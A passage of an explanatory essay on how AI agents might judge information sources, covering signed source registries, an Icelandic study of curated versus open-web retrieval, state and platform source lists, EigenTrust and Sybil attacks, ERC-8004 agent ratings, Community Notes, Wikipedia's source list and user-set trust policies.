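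If the pharmacy passes, the registry publishes an entry signed with its private key. The entry lists the section of the site and the subjects it covers, the uses it supports (such as citing a page or acting on it), the reasons for the decision and an expiry date. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five agent registries, one of which pairs signed entries with a status list that a program can check to see whether an entry has been withdrawn.

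Before relying on the pharmacy's advice, an agent checks the signature, the status and the expiry date. It also has to know which registries to accept. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a root body that keeps a catalogue of trusted registries but no records of individual agents. *Beyond DNS* (2025) suggests that industries such as healthcare could run registries through consortia, with certifications from accredited bodies. If information sources were registered the same way, doctors and journalists could run separate lists. But the root body would have a lot of power, because it could cut off a whole registry at once.

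Agents should download the list instead of asking about one page at a time, because those queries would show the registry what people are reading about.

If the pharmacy stops checking its pages, the registry warns it before suspending its entry. If someone hijacks the domain, the registry suspends the entry first and explains afterwards. Either way, the pharmacy can appeal to people who took no part in the decision.

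The registry also needs to distinguish sources that failed assessment from sources that nobody has assessed. Most of the web will always be unassessed. An agent that treats a missing entry as a failure would trust an excellent blog that never applied no more than it trusts a known fraud.

### Advisory and binding lists

An agent with an advisory list can still use an unlisted source that offers good evidence, but a binding list prevents this. A list can become binding because the law requires agents to follow it or because a developer builds it into a hard filter. Users can avoid a developer's filter by switching agents, but a legal requirement is harder to avoid.

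The same list can be advisory for some uses and binding for others. An agent might read any page about a drug, cite unlisted pages with a warning, and change a prescription only on the advice of a listed source. Wrongly excluding a source then does less harm, because people can still find it, and the strictest rule applies where wrongly admitting a source is most dangerous.

Advisory lists have a practical weakness, which is that a model may mostly ignore them. A study from Iceland measured how much.

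### An Icelandic comparison

Iceland scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the EU. Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but editorially independent service at the University of Iceland, answers the public's questions about the EU and was preparing to use AI to do so. Before the AI service launched, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of producing the answers.

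The researchers used AI to write 287 questions based on the public debate, and Google's Gemini models answered each one twice. One answer drew only on an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. The other drew on open web search, with an instruction to prefer domains on a trusted list. Five reviewers then made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. The reviewers were paid students with a background in European affairs, including one doctoral student and one undergraduate, although the paper calls them domain experts.

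The reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they examined (65 of 187). Each web answer cited about six sources, so the flags fell on roughly 10% of all citations. Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthy sources and 23 for irrelevant ones. In their comments, reviewers objected most often to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports where a primary source existed.

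Reviewers flagged a source in only 6% of the archive answers, but the two figures aren't comparable, because reviewers could flag archive articles only for being out of date. The archive's main problem was coverage. Its answers addressed the question in 48.5% of evaluations, compared with 91.5% for web answers. When the archive had nothing useful, the answer usually made that clear. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of archive answers and 72% of web answers publishable with minor edits.

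These figures suggest a compromise in which the service tries the archive first and searches the web only when the archive falls short. It would then search for about half of all questions. If 35% of those answers had a flagged source, the share across all answers would be:

51.5% × 35% ≈ 18%

That would halve the problem without leaving many more questions unanswered. The real figure could be higher, since the questions a 2013 archive can't answer may also have the worst web sources.

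Readers couldn't have spotted the weak sources from the writing. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as those without one (90% versus 93%), and the researchers found no significant difference in how well the two groups of answers read.

In a separate experiment, the researchers ran the web search with and without a list of almost a hundred trusted domains. With the list, the share of citations that went to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. This measures how closely the model followed the list rather than the quality of its citations, since a source outside the list isn't necessarily bad. Still, a registry that reaches a model only through its prompt will probably have limited influence. The researchers didn't test a hard filter, which would have restricted the model to the listed domains but probably left more questions unanswered.

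The list also had problems. It came from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built with help from AI. None of the eleven websites in its section on reputable news outlets publishes news in Icelandic. The section leaves out RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. It includes European Movement Ireland, which promotes Irish ties with the EU, although the same prompt bars the model from using advocacy groups as evidence for facts.

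The service's web search never cited RÚV in its 287 answers. The list may not be the cause, because RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it in the separate experiment. The main differences between the two experiments were the output format and a gap of a few days. Small technical changes can apparently alter which sources an agent cites, so a registry would have to test each agent to find out whether its list has any effect.

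Some of the reviewers' flags show that a registry entry needs more detail than a single rating for each domain. Vísir, a mainstream news site, received eight flags, but every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by a member of the public, not on the newsroom's work. One reviewer rejected a page as evidence for a fact but accepted it in an answer that described the public debate.

No real users asked the study's questions, and the reviewers knew which method had produced each answer. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, so most flags are one student's opinion. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people might see reviewers who specialise in EU affairs as pro-EU. The archive's poor coverage is probably a firmer result than the 35%, although it partly reflects this archive's age.

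The researchers don't recommend a mandatory list because it "concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains the list", which they consider an uncomfortable position for a public body. They would prefer services to measure and disclose the quality of their sources, perhaps with labels from an independent organisation. Caution makes sense here because Iceland's foreign ministry, which had no role in the study, funds the service and belongs to the government that proposed the referendum. If Icelanders' agents had to follow the service's list, ministers would have a strong reason to want a say in it.

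### Lists backed by authority

Governments and expert bodies already have schemes that sort sources.

| Scheme | Who decides | Test | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's list of approved news sources | The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | Political orientation, performance and influence | None in published accounts of the list |
| China's standard for AI training data | The AI developer, subject to assessment | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content | None for a rejected source |
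| Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act | The online platform, which consults a regulator or press council if in doubt | The outlet's own declaration about its ownership, independence and oversight | Mediation or out-of-court settlement |
| US National Academy of Medicine criteria, as used by YouTube | YouTube | Science-based, objective, transparent and accountable | Only through YouTube |

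China's list is binding. The August 2025 version has 1,456 government-run outlets, and other websites may republish news only from those, according to the China Media Project (2025). Unlisted outlets can still publish their own stories. A similar rule would restrict agents more than websites, since agents mostly use news by passing on other people's reporting. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also forbid companies to spread information from unauthorised sources, according to Xinhua's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022).

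The regulator has used the list against independent-minded journalism. It dropped Caixin, a respected business publication, in 2021. Lingua Sinica's *Whitelist Wipeout* (2025) reports that in 2025 it left out *Sanlian Life Weekly*, a news magazine that had recently investigated flooding in Beijing and arrests across regional boundaries. The timing doesn't prove that the articles were the reason, but editors elsewhere will probably assume they were. The list has more than quadrupled from 340 outlets in 2016, but largely through the addition of official government accounts, so a long list can still offer a narrow range of views.

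China's standard for generative AI, in force since November 2025 and translated into English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), requires developers to check a random sample from each source before collecting training data from it, and to check again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use the source. The prohibited content includes obscenity, defamation and ethnic hatred, but also anything that harms the "national image". If 60 of a newspaper's 1,000 articles embarrass the government, developers have to discard the other 940 as well. The model then never learns from the newspaper, and users cannot restore the missing material by changing a setting.

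Article 18 of the European Union's Media Freedom Act protects news outlets from hasty removal by very large online platforms. To qualify, an outlet must declare that it discloses its owners, is editorially independent of governments and political parties, answers to a regulator or a recognised press council, and has people review any AI-generated content. If the platform accepts the declaration and later wants to suspend or restrict the outlet's content for breaking its terms, it must normally give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, with exceptions that include illegal content. An outlet that faces repeated restrictions can demand talks with the platform and ask a board of European regulators for an opinion. Platforms must publish yearly figures on the declarations they reject.

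The declaration doesn't show that an outlet is accurate. According to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026), a platform should judge it only on the declared points and shouldn't reject it for lack of supporting documents. Fact-checkers can report a false declaration, and the platform should then ask the regulator or press council. This works well if that body is independent, but not if the government controls it. The guidelines also ask platforms to publish declarations in machine-readable form, which an agent could use to find out who owns an outlet.

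The US National Academy of Medicine, an independent advisory body, published principles for credible health sources in 2021. They rely partly on existing vetting, such as hospital accreditation and peer review. YouTube used the principles to label videos from health organisations and feature them prominently in health searches, and later let individual doctors and nurses apply. The Academy doesn't certify channels itself, so a nurse whom YouTube rejects can't appeal to the Academy.

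Vetting an institution doesn't guarantee the quality of its pages. Among the health pages that ChatGPT cited in the audit by Jacques and colleagues, only 13.3% of those from medical institutions listed references, while every encyclopedia page did. A registry that presumed hospitals credible would admit many pages that list no references.

### The case for a central list

A central list makes good use of scarce expertise. A pharmacist may need an hour to check whether a page about a drug reflects current evidence, and most patients couldn't do it. Jacques and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that 88% of American adults lack proficient health literacy. With a registry, one pharmacist's hour can help everyone who asks about that drug. Telling patients to judge sources for themselves gives the least protection to those who most need help.

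A registry would also treat people more consistently. If two patients' agents search different indexes but use the same medical registry, their sources will at least have passed the same test.

Fraud is where central control helps most. A binding allowlist keeps out a fake pharmacy that opened this morning without anyone having to notice it. A listed site that criminals take over is harder to stop, and the damage depends on how fast the registry's decision reaches agents:

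people deceived = people deceived per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours until agents update)

Suppose the hijacked site deceives 200 people an hour, and the registry takes three hours to notice and another hour to decide to remove it. If agents update their lists once a day, up to 5,600 people could lose money. With hourly updates, the maximum is 1,000. A registry should therefore put as much effort into fast updates as into fast decisions. Without a registry, each developer would have to discover the fraud separately, and some would take much longer.

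### Capture, delay and bias

These benefits depend on the registry being run honestly, and China's list shows what can happen when the government controls it. Capture can also be less obvious. If large hospitals and newspapers supply the experts who write the criteria, the criteria may describe what those institutions already do, even if everyone acts in good faith. Capture matters more when the list is binding, because whoever controls the list controls what every agent can use.

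Delay is harder to avoid. If a registry employed 100 assessors and each completed one assessment a week for 45 weeks a year, they would finish 4,500 a year. At that rate, assessing all 12,765 websites that NewsGuard has rated would take almost three years. A charity founded after an earthquake can't wait that long to be listed. The registry could issue provisional entries after checking identity and ownership, but this would also help fraudsters who had prepared their paperwork.

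AI could shorten the queue. Einarsson and colleagues suggest that a second model could vet each cited page against explicit criteria as the agent answers. This would make each question more expensive to answer. It could also bring back the problem registries are supposed to solve, since models tend to favour famous names over reliable ones. The registry would need to test the vetting model on pages with the names removed.

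Established institutions have an advantage even under fair criteria, because they can handle the paperwork more easily. A registry could reduce this advantage by accepting different kinds of evidence that a source meets the same standard. For example, an anonymous engineer who can't name an editor could show that other engineers had checked her past warnings and found them correct. Such assessments take longer and require more judgment, so a registry under pressure to clear its queue will probably neglect them.

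Speakers of small languages may be affected most. About 370,000 people speak Icelandic, and a global registry has little commercial reason to hire assessors who can read it. Even the list in the study, which was made in Iceland, had no Icelandic-language outlets in its news section. Agents using a global registry would have to rely more on English-language news about Iceland. Local newspapers would lose readers, and people would learn about their own politics from foreign reporting. A registry could instead recognise assessments by a national body, such as a press council, and publish how much of each language's news its list covers. Neither measure helps much if the government controls the national body.

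Most of these problems are much less serious when the list is advisory, because an agent can still use the new charity, the engineer and the Icelandic newspaper. But an advisory list protects less against fraud, so binding rules are sometimes worth having, and the registry then needs safeguards to make them tolerable.

### Safeguards

A registry should publish specific reasons for each decision. If it writes "three of the 40 articles we sampled contained errors that you had known about for more than 30 days" instead of "insufficient editorial standards", the outlet can dispute the count or fix the problem. The registry may have to withhold some details, such as how it detects fake websites, but it should then give them to whoever hears an appeal.

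A registry's reasons for its decisions are less useful if it can quietly rewrite them. A public log like those used in Certificate Transparency would preserve each decision and its reasons, and it should also record changes to the criteria. If a registry introduced a rule against anonymous authors in March and 300 sources lost their entries in April, anyone could see the connection. Researchers could check whether the losses fell mainly on small outlets or on one side of politics.

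Appeals should go to a separate body with its own budget and members the registry can't dismiss. It needs the power to restore entries, not just recommend restoring them. A source should normally stay listed during its appeal, because a newspaper that wins after six months off the list may already have closed. Where delay could cause serious harm, as with a hijacked pharmacy website, the registry could suspend the entry immediately, provided the appeal body hears the case within, say, two days. Appeals should be free for small sources, or only large ones will use them.

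Expiry dates make the registry recheck sources that may have changed. This matters for sources like the Icelandic archive, where experts had approved every article and all the flags were for being out of date. But expiry can also penalize a source for the registry's backlog. If the pharmacy applies for renewal on time and no assessor is free, its entry should stay valid for a grace period and then change to "not recently assessed", which agents shouldn't treat as a failure. The grace period should depend on the subject, because advice about a new drug goes out of date sooner than an article about medieval history.

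The organisation that certifies sources shouldn't also run the service that answers questions. Einarsson and colleagues kept Evrópuvefur's own site off the trusted list during their study so that they could measure the quality of outside sources. They suggest adding it for everyday use, which is sensible because reviewers sometimes found that the service had a better article than the one the model cited. But the service would then be approving its own work. An outside assessor could check the service's archive by the same criteria as any other source, including whether its articles are trustworthy as well as current.

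A registry has to be separate from AI companies in its funding as well as its organisation. If one AI company provides most of a registry's income, the registry will hesitate to reject that company's publishing partners. Charging every developer that uses the list, and capping the share of income from any one company, would reduce this dependence. Public funding could cover languages and subjects that bring in little revenue, as long as ministers can't withdraw it after a decision they dislike.

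## Decentralised reputation

A decentralised reputation system tries to do without a registry's central judge by combining the ratings or behaviour of many parties into a score.

### How trust spreads through a network

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), designed such a system for file-sharing networks, where strangers often passed around fake files. Each user rates the files they download. Their trust in another user is the number of good files minus the number of bad ones, with negative totals set to zero. The system then scales each user's ratings so that they add up to 1, because otherwise a cheat could give friends enormous scores. Finally it combines everyone's ratings, and the ratings of trusted users count for more:

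t(k+1) = (1 − a)Cᵀt(k) + a·p

- t(k) is the list of everyone's scores after k rounds of calculation. The scores add up to 1.
- C is the table of ratings. The entry in row i and column j is the share of user i's trust that goes to user j.
- ᵀ means that the table is turned on its side, so that the calculation adds up the trust each user receives.
- p is the list of starting trust, which says how much trust each user gets before anyone has rated them.
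- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight p has.

The software repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 users.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo publish advice about medicines and rate one another honestly. Ana gives 75% of her trust to Ben and 25% to Cleo. Ben splits his equally between Ana and Cleo, and Cleo gives all of hers to Ana. If a is 0.2 and all three get equal starting trust, Ana ends up with 41% of the total:

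0.8 × (0.5 × 0.314 + 1 × 0.275) + 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.41

The 0.314 and 0.275 are the final scores of Ben and Cleo.

Now a supplement seller creates seven false identities that trust only one another. No honest rater trusts them or changes a rating, so the outcome depends entirely on p.

| Who gets starting trust | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Seven false identities together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten identities equally | 12% | 9% | 8% | 70% |
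| Ana, Ben and Cleo equally | 41% | 31% | 27% | 0% |
| Ana, Ben, Cleo and one false identity equally | 31% | 24% | 21% | 25% |
| Cleo alone | 39% | 24% | 37% | 0% |

If everyone gets the same starting trust, each false identity has 10% and outranks both Ben and Cleo. With 97 false identities, the cluster would hold 97% of all trust. A cluster that no outsider trusts always ends up with the same share of total trust as its members receive in p.

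The choice of p also affects honest people. When only Cleo gets starting trust, she overtakes Ben, although nobody has changed their opinion of either of them.

Someone therefore has to decide whom to trust before there are any scores. Kamvar and colleagues call these pre-trusted users essential and suggest a very small group, such as the network's designers. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) concludes that EigenTrust "cannot be regarded as fully distributed" for this reason. In a system for information sources, the pre-trusted group might consist of national academies, libraries and a few newspapers. Choosing this group would raise the same dispute as choosing an approved list, although the group would be smaller.

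Even a good choice of p doesn't keep false identities out completely. If one of them fools Cleo into giving it a tenth of her trust, the cluster ends up with about 10% of all trust, because its members pass trust on only to each other.

In simulations where 40% of users were cheats who praised one another, EigenTrust cut the share of downloads that were fake from about 87% to about 10%. Cheats did better when some of them shared only good files and used the reputation they earned to vouch for others who shared only fakes. A propagandist could copy this with a few respectable local news sites that recommend much worse ones. EigenTrust also didn't address a user who sends a virus once in every 100 downloads. A publisher that is honest about everything except one profitable drug would present the same problem.

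Information is harder to rate accurately than files are. People who download a song soon find out whether it is fake, but people who read that two drugs are safe together usually never learn whether the page was right, so their ratings may show only that they found it clear or agreeable.

### What it takes to stop false identities

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities or averages their input. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

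One defence is to make every newcomer solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 people. If the system doesn't test everyone at once, the attacker can reuse the same computer for one identity after another. Existing members could vouch for newcomers instead, but if a newcomer needs only ten members to vouch for it, ten false members can admit as many more as they like. Douceur concludes that these defences would work only if everyone had nearly equal resources, all checks happened at the same time, and the number of members required to vouch for a newcomer exceeded the number of cheats in the whole system.

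Some systems that seem to work without a central authority depend on one. Douceur mentions a storage network that identified its members by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, the body that coordinates those addresses. An agent that counts websites as separate voices relies in the same way on companies that sell domain names to almost anyone. The Pravda network has about 150 websites. At $10 a year each, 150 domain names would cost $1,500 a year.

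*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that if a rule scores participants only by the pattern of ratings, and not by who they are, it can't prevent people from gaining rank through false identities. The only exception is a rule that gives everyone the same score, which is useless. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) sketches the proof. An attacker creates a false copy of every participant and reproduces all the ratings among them. The rule can't distinguish the copies from the originals, so the attacker's copy of the top-ranked source scores as high as the real one. According to *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), the result holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

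Rules that resist the attack measure trust from a particular starting point, such as the user. One of them, max-flow, treats each rating as a pipe with limited capacity and scores a source by how much trust can flow to it from the user. False identities can rate each other as much as they like, but trust can reach them only through ratings that honest people gave to one of them. An attacker therefore can't raise their own score this way, though Loiseau notes that they may still gain rank. Another rule, PathRank, is based on the shortest chain of ratings from the user to the source. False identities can't shorten that chain, so they improve neither the attacker's score nor their rank.

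Tang found that the rules that are hardest to manipulate tend to use less of what people have reported. For example, if an agent considers only the shortest chain, a source that one trusted friend recommends can score as high as one that a hundred recommend.

Max-flow also limits the score of each false identity but not the number of identities, so their combined score can grow without limit, as Stannat and colleagues point out. This would be dangerous for agents, because Chen and colleagues found in tests that they are swayed by how many apparently separate sources agree. An agent could reduce the danger by calculating how much trust can reach all the agreeing sources together, since the same few honest ratings would then limit the total. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, proposes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user, which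 helps most when it is difficult for an attacker to join again as another user.

### A reputation system for agents

The largest recent attempt to build open reputation for AI agents uses blockchains, which are shared public records that no single party can quietly rewrite. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, August 2025) proposed three registries. One gives each agent an identity, another records feedback from its clients, and the third records independent checks of its work. Clients rate agents, not information sources, but a newspaper could register an agent that answers questions from its archive, and feedback on that agent would then serve as a rating of the newspaper.

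ERC-8004 launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
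| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent, and about 99% or more of ratings came with no proof of payment or of a completed task.

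The rating scale is also nearly unlimited. Some people entered stars out of five, some entered percentages, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars. A single extreme rating can distort a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Using the median would prevent this, but an attacker could still add hundreds of ordinary-looking ratings for a few dollars.

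The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain than the rest, because Xiong and colleagues flagged accounts whose first funds could be traced to the same account, and unrelated people can share a funder. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks automated.

The designers didn't intend the raw average to serve as a trust score. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* leaves scoring to outside services, and the specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks. Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to judge the reviewers didn't exist yet, and that nobody on these blockchains had deployed the registry for independent checks. Their data cover only the first few months, so the system may improve. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study that also found many registrations and little real activity.

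Higher costs would deter only some abuse. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes people who open many accounts with one agent each from people who register many agents under one account. Limiting registrations per account would not stop the first group, and checking that each account belongs to a real person would not stop the second. Requiring proof of payment would help more, although an agent's owner could pay the agent from another account and get most of the money back.

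In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, the purpose of such records is to make specific claims auditable, such as the claim that a payment took place. That aim seems realistic. A public record can prove that a client paid a newspaper's agent for an answer, but not that the answer was right.

### Ratings by ordinary readers

Surveys of ordinary people avoid many of these problems, because the researchers choose who takes part. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked nearly 2,000 Americans how familiar they were with each of 60 news sites and how much they trusted it. The sites included mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and publishers of fabricated stories.

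Democrats and Republicans disagreed a lot about mainstream outlets, but both trusted them more than the other two kinds. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. This is impressive for people who had done no research, though many of the sites were easy to judge.

The ratings became much less accurate when the researchers excluded people who didn't know the outlet. Most people had never heard of the fabricated sites and distrusted them for that reason, usually correctly. This makes popularity a proxy for accuracy, which works only as long as most unfamiliar sites are bad. Ratings based on it would penalise a good specialist newsletter on drug safety.

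The participants also had little reason to cheat. But if such ratings decided which sources agents used, outlets would ask their loyal readers to vote. Choosing raters at random would make that much harder, but somebody would have to draw the sample and decide which groups to balance. Giving each party equal weight makes sense in the United States, where there are two, but is much harder in a country with eight.

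### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, uses a rule that gives less power to one-sided crowds. Volunteers write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the software models each rating like this:

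predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale that the software works out from past ratings, without anyone labelling people as left or right. If a note is popular mainly with one side, the last part of the formula accounts for this and iₙ stays low. X has generally required an iₙ of at least 0.40 to show a note.

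Suppose 90 people from one side and 10 from the other rate two notes. All of the 90 and none of the 10 like the first note, while 80% of each side like the second. A plain average gives the first note 90% approval and the second 80%. If both sides count equally, the first gets 50% and the second 80%, so the second ranks higher.

The notes that appear are mostly accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about Covid vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note cuts further reposts of a post by about 46%, but total reposts over the post's life by only about 12%, because most of the spread happens before the note appears.

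The rule's drawback is that few notes appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never reached the public. Some of these were bad, but others were probably correct notes that one side refused to accept. A team including the misinformation researcher Filippo Menczer simulated the system in 2025 and found that 5–20% of raters, acting together, could keep helpful notes from appearing.

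X could ask its volunteers to rate news outlets in the same way, and agents could prefer outlets that both sides trust. But an agent shouldn't treat a missing endorsement as a bad sign, since a correct report that one side hates wouldn't get one. The rule would also help little with most medical questions, because opinions about warfarin don't follow political lines, and people who disagree about politics can easily believe the same myth about a drug.

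Community Notes also depends on an outside authority to limit false identities. Contributors need a phone number from a carrier that X trusts, so phone companies do part of the identity checking that Douceur said an authority must do.

### Wikipedia's list of sources

Wikipedia's editors settle disputes about sources by discussion. The English edition keeps a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability editors have debated repeatedly. The results of these debates also reach agents, because models train on Wikipedia and often cite it.

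An entry usually begins when an editor questions a source on a public noticeboard. A source qualifies for the list after at least two substantial discussions or one formal request for comment, which typically stays open for about a month. An uninvolved editor then reads the arguments and writes up the outcome. Editors are supposed to judge arguments by Wikipedia's policies rather than count votes. This offers some protection against false identities, because twenty accounts that repeat one weak argument shouldn't carry more weight than one account.

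The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", the last meaning that editors should normally not use the source at all. A separate blacklist blocks links to some sites. A source's rating can vary by subject. For example, editors treat Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science, but not on other subjects.

Wikipedia editors' written reasons for judging a source can be more useful to an AI agent than a score, such as the 44.5 points NewsGuard gives China Daily. In 2021, editors narrowly decided against deprecating the paper, partly because there are few other sources on events in mainland China. Wikipedia's entry in its list of sources accepts the paper as a source for the Chinese government's position and warns about its bias.

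Almost anyone can join a discussion, but many debates draw only a few dozen editors, most of them experienced, because newcomers rarely know that the noticeboard exists. Participation is formally restricted on some subjects, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, where editors generally need 500 edits and a month-old account.

Criticism of the list grew in 2025. In February the Media Research Center, a conservative group, accused Wikipedia of shutting out right-leaning media. In September Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, called for an end to source blacklists. In October Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site, about what he considered left-wing bias, including in the source list.

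The Foundation responds that volunteers decide what Wikipedia says, through public discussions and under policies that require neutrality. Defenders add that a missing entry doesn't bar a source, and that the list also rejects left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats while accepting *The Wall Street Journal*. These examples don't settle the matter, for the same reason that NewsGuard's chosen pairs didn't. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza found that the news outlets Wikipedia cites lean moderately liberal, and that differences in factual reliability didn't explain this. They studied citations in articles, not the list itself, but the finding gives the critics some support.

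Wikipedia's great strength is that critics can read the whole debate about a source and reopen it with new evidence. Doing so takes patience and knowledge of Wikipedia's rules. A small newspaper that wants a better rating may struggle to find a Wikipedia editor willing to spend a month arguing its case, and its own staff would have a conflict of interest if they argued it themselves.

### Who gains power

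Decentralised systems spread out the work of judging, but some people still have much more influence than others. In EigenTrust, these are the founders, who usually choose the pre-trusted peers. In other systems, they are the people who submit ratings. Xiong and colleagues found 29,444 ratings of 4,310 agents on BNB Smart Chain, all written by just 76 reviewers.

Defences against false identities can shift power towards the rich. If every identity costs $10, a company can buy 10,000 of them for $100,000, while most readers will buy one or none. On Ethereum, 1% of the accounts that hold registered agents own 58.5% of those agents. Checking that each rater is a different person avoids this shift, but it gives power to whoever does the checking and could expose people who need to stay anonymous.

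The operators of the software have the most direct control. X can change the threshold for showing a note, the requirements for contributors or the formula itself. It publishes the code and data, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and notice a change, which is more than most search companies allow. But outsiders can't make X display the result they think is right. In the online discussion of ERC-8004, a developer objected that a single shared registry would force every agent to find and identify others in the same way. Another Ethereum proposal, ERC-8107, lets each participant refuse to rely on an agent no matter how many others endorse it.

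Popularity can also reinforce itself. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest users and always sent downloaders to the one with the highest score. One user ended up supplying almost every file, but which user it was changed from run to run. The dominant user was no better than the others and had only gained an early lead. When the software instead chose users at random in proportion to their scores, and reserved 10% of downloads for users with no reputation, the busiest user supplied only 8%. Agents could give new sources a similar chance on low-risk questions, although Kamvar and colleagues warn that false identities can flood the share reserved for newcomers.

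Popularity matters less when events show which sources were right. Loiseau describes the Brier score for weather forecasts, which gives a forecaster 1 − (1 − q)² points, where q is the probability they gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who says there is a 90% chance of sun gets 0.99 points if it is sunny and 0.19 if it rains. Forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Agents could score sources this way on elections, company results and delivery times, and fake endorsements wouldn't help a source that kept getting them wrong. The method can't score a page about the drug warfarin until someone collects evidence on what happened to the patients.

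## Trust policies set by users

Registries and reputation scores rely on people who judge sources for users they don't know. Users can instead write their agent's trust policy themselves or choose one that someone else has written.

### A policy in plain rules

Someone who takes warfarin and follows politics might give an agent these instructions:

1. For medicines, rely only on drug regulators and peer-reviewed reviews. Read other pages for leads, but don't cite them as proof.
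2. For politics, use at least two outlets of differing outlook, and tell me where they disagree.
3. For restaurants and hobbies, use anything.
4. Never buy, send or change anything because of a single site I don't know.
5. If qualifying sources conflict about a medicine, show me both sides and take no action.
6. If no source qualifies, say so before offering anything else.

Suppose this person asks whether a new migraine drug is safe with warfarin. The agent finds a regulator's label that warns against the combination, a peer-reviewed review that found no interaction, and a forum where eleven people report no trouble. Rule 1 excludes the forum as proof. The label and the review both qualify but conflict, so under rule 5 the agent explains each, says which is more recent, and leaves the prescription unchanged. If no regulator or review had covered the combination, the agent would say so before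 offering the manufacturer's press release, marked as such. Einarsson and colleagues think an honest "I cannot answer that from my sources" is close to what people should want from a public service.

Rule 2 is harder to apply because somebody has to decide which outlets differ in outlook. The Icelandic researchers classified outlets by their audiences. If 40% of an outlet's readers are on the right and 15% are on the left, its skew is +0.25, which they compared with the figure for the whole population. An agent could require one outlet from each side. But for a vote on EU talks, the researchers thought the divide between nationalists and internationalists mattered more than the one between left and right. Outlets that differ on one scale can agree on the other. An agent also can't tell the slant of a particular article from the outlet's audience.

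Software can enforce some of these rules. A domain filter can limit the agent to regulators' websites, and a confirmation step outside the model can stop a purchase. The rest depend on the model's judgment, such as whether a question about compulsory vaccination counts as medicine or politics. Instructions in a prompt control that judgment only weakly, as the small effect of Iceland's trusted-domain list showed. However, Song and colleagues reduced agents' favouritism towards certain sites by supplying missing information about the items and prompting the agents to reconsider what they had assumed from a site's name. A separate program that checks the sources of each draft answer against the user's rules would probably be safer.

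### PICS and Lessig's objection

The idea of letting users choose their own filters is about thirty years old. In 1995 several governments proposed restricting what people could publish online, often to protect children. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, developed the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) as an alternative. In *PICS*, Resnick and Miller (1996) explain that the system separated labels from filters. A publisher, a charity or a teacher could label any page, for example by how violent it was, and parents could choose which labels their software acted on. Labels could include a digital signature and a hash of the page, much as Content Credentials do for photographs now.

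Resnick and Miller expected that many parents would find the settings too complicated, so they suggested ready-made packages, such as an "Internet for kids" from UNICEF. According to Resnick's *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ*, a companion format later let a parent install a package with one click.

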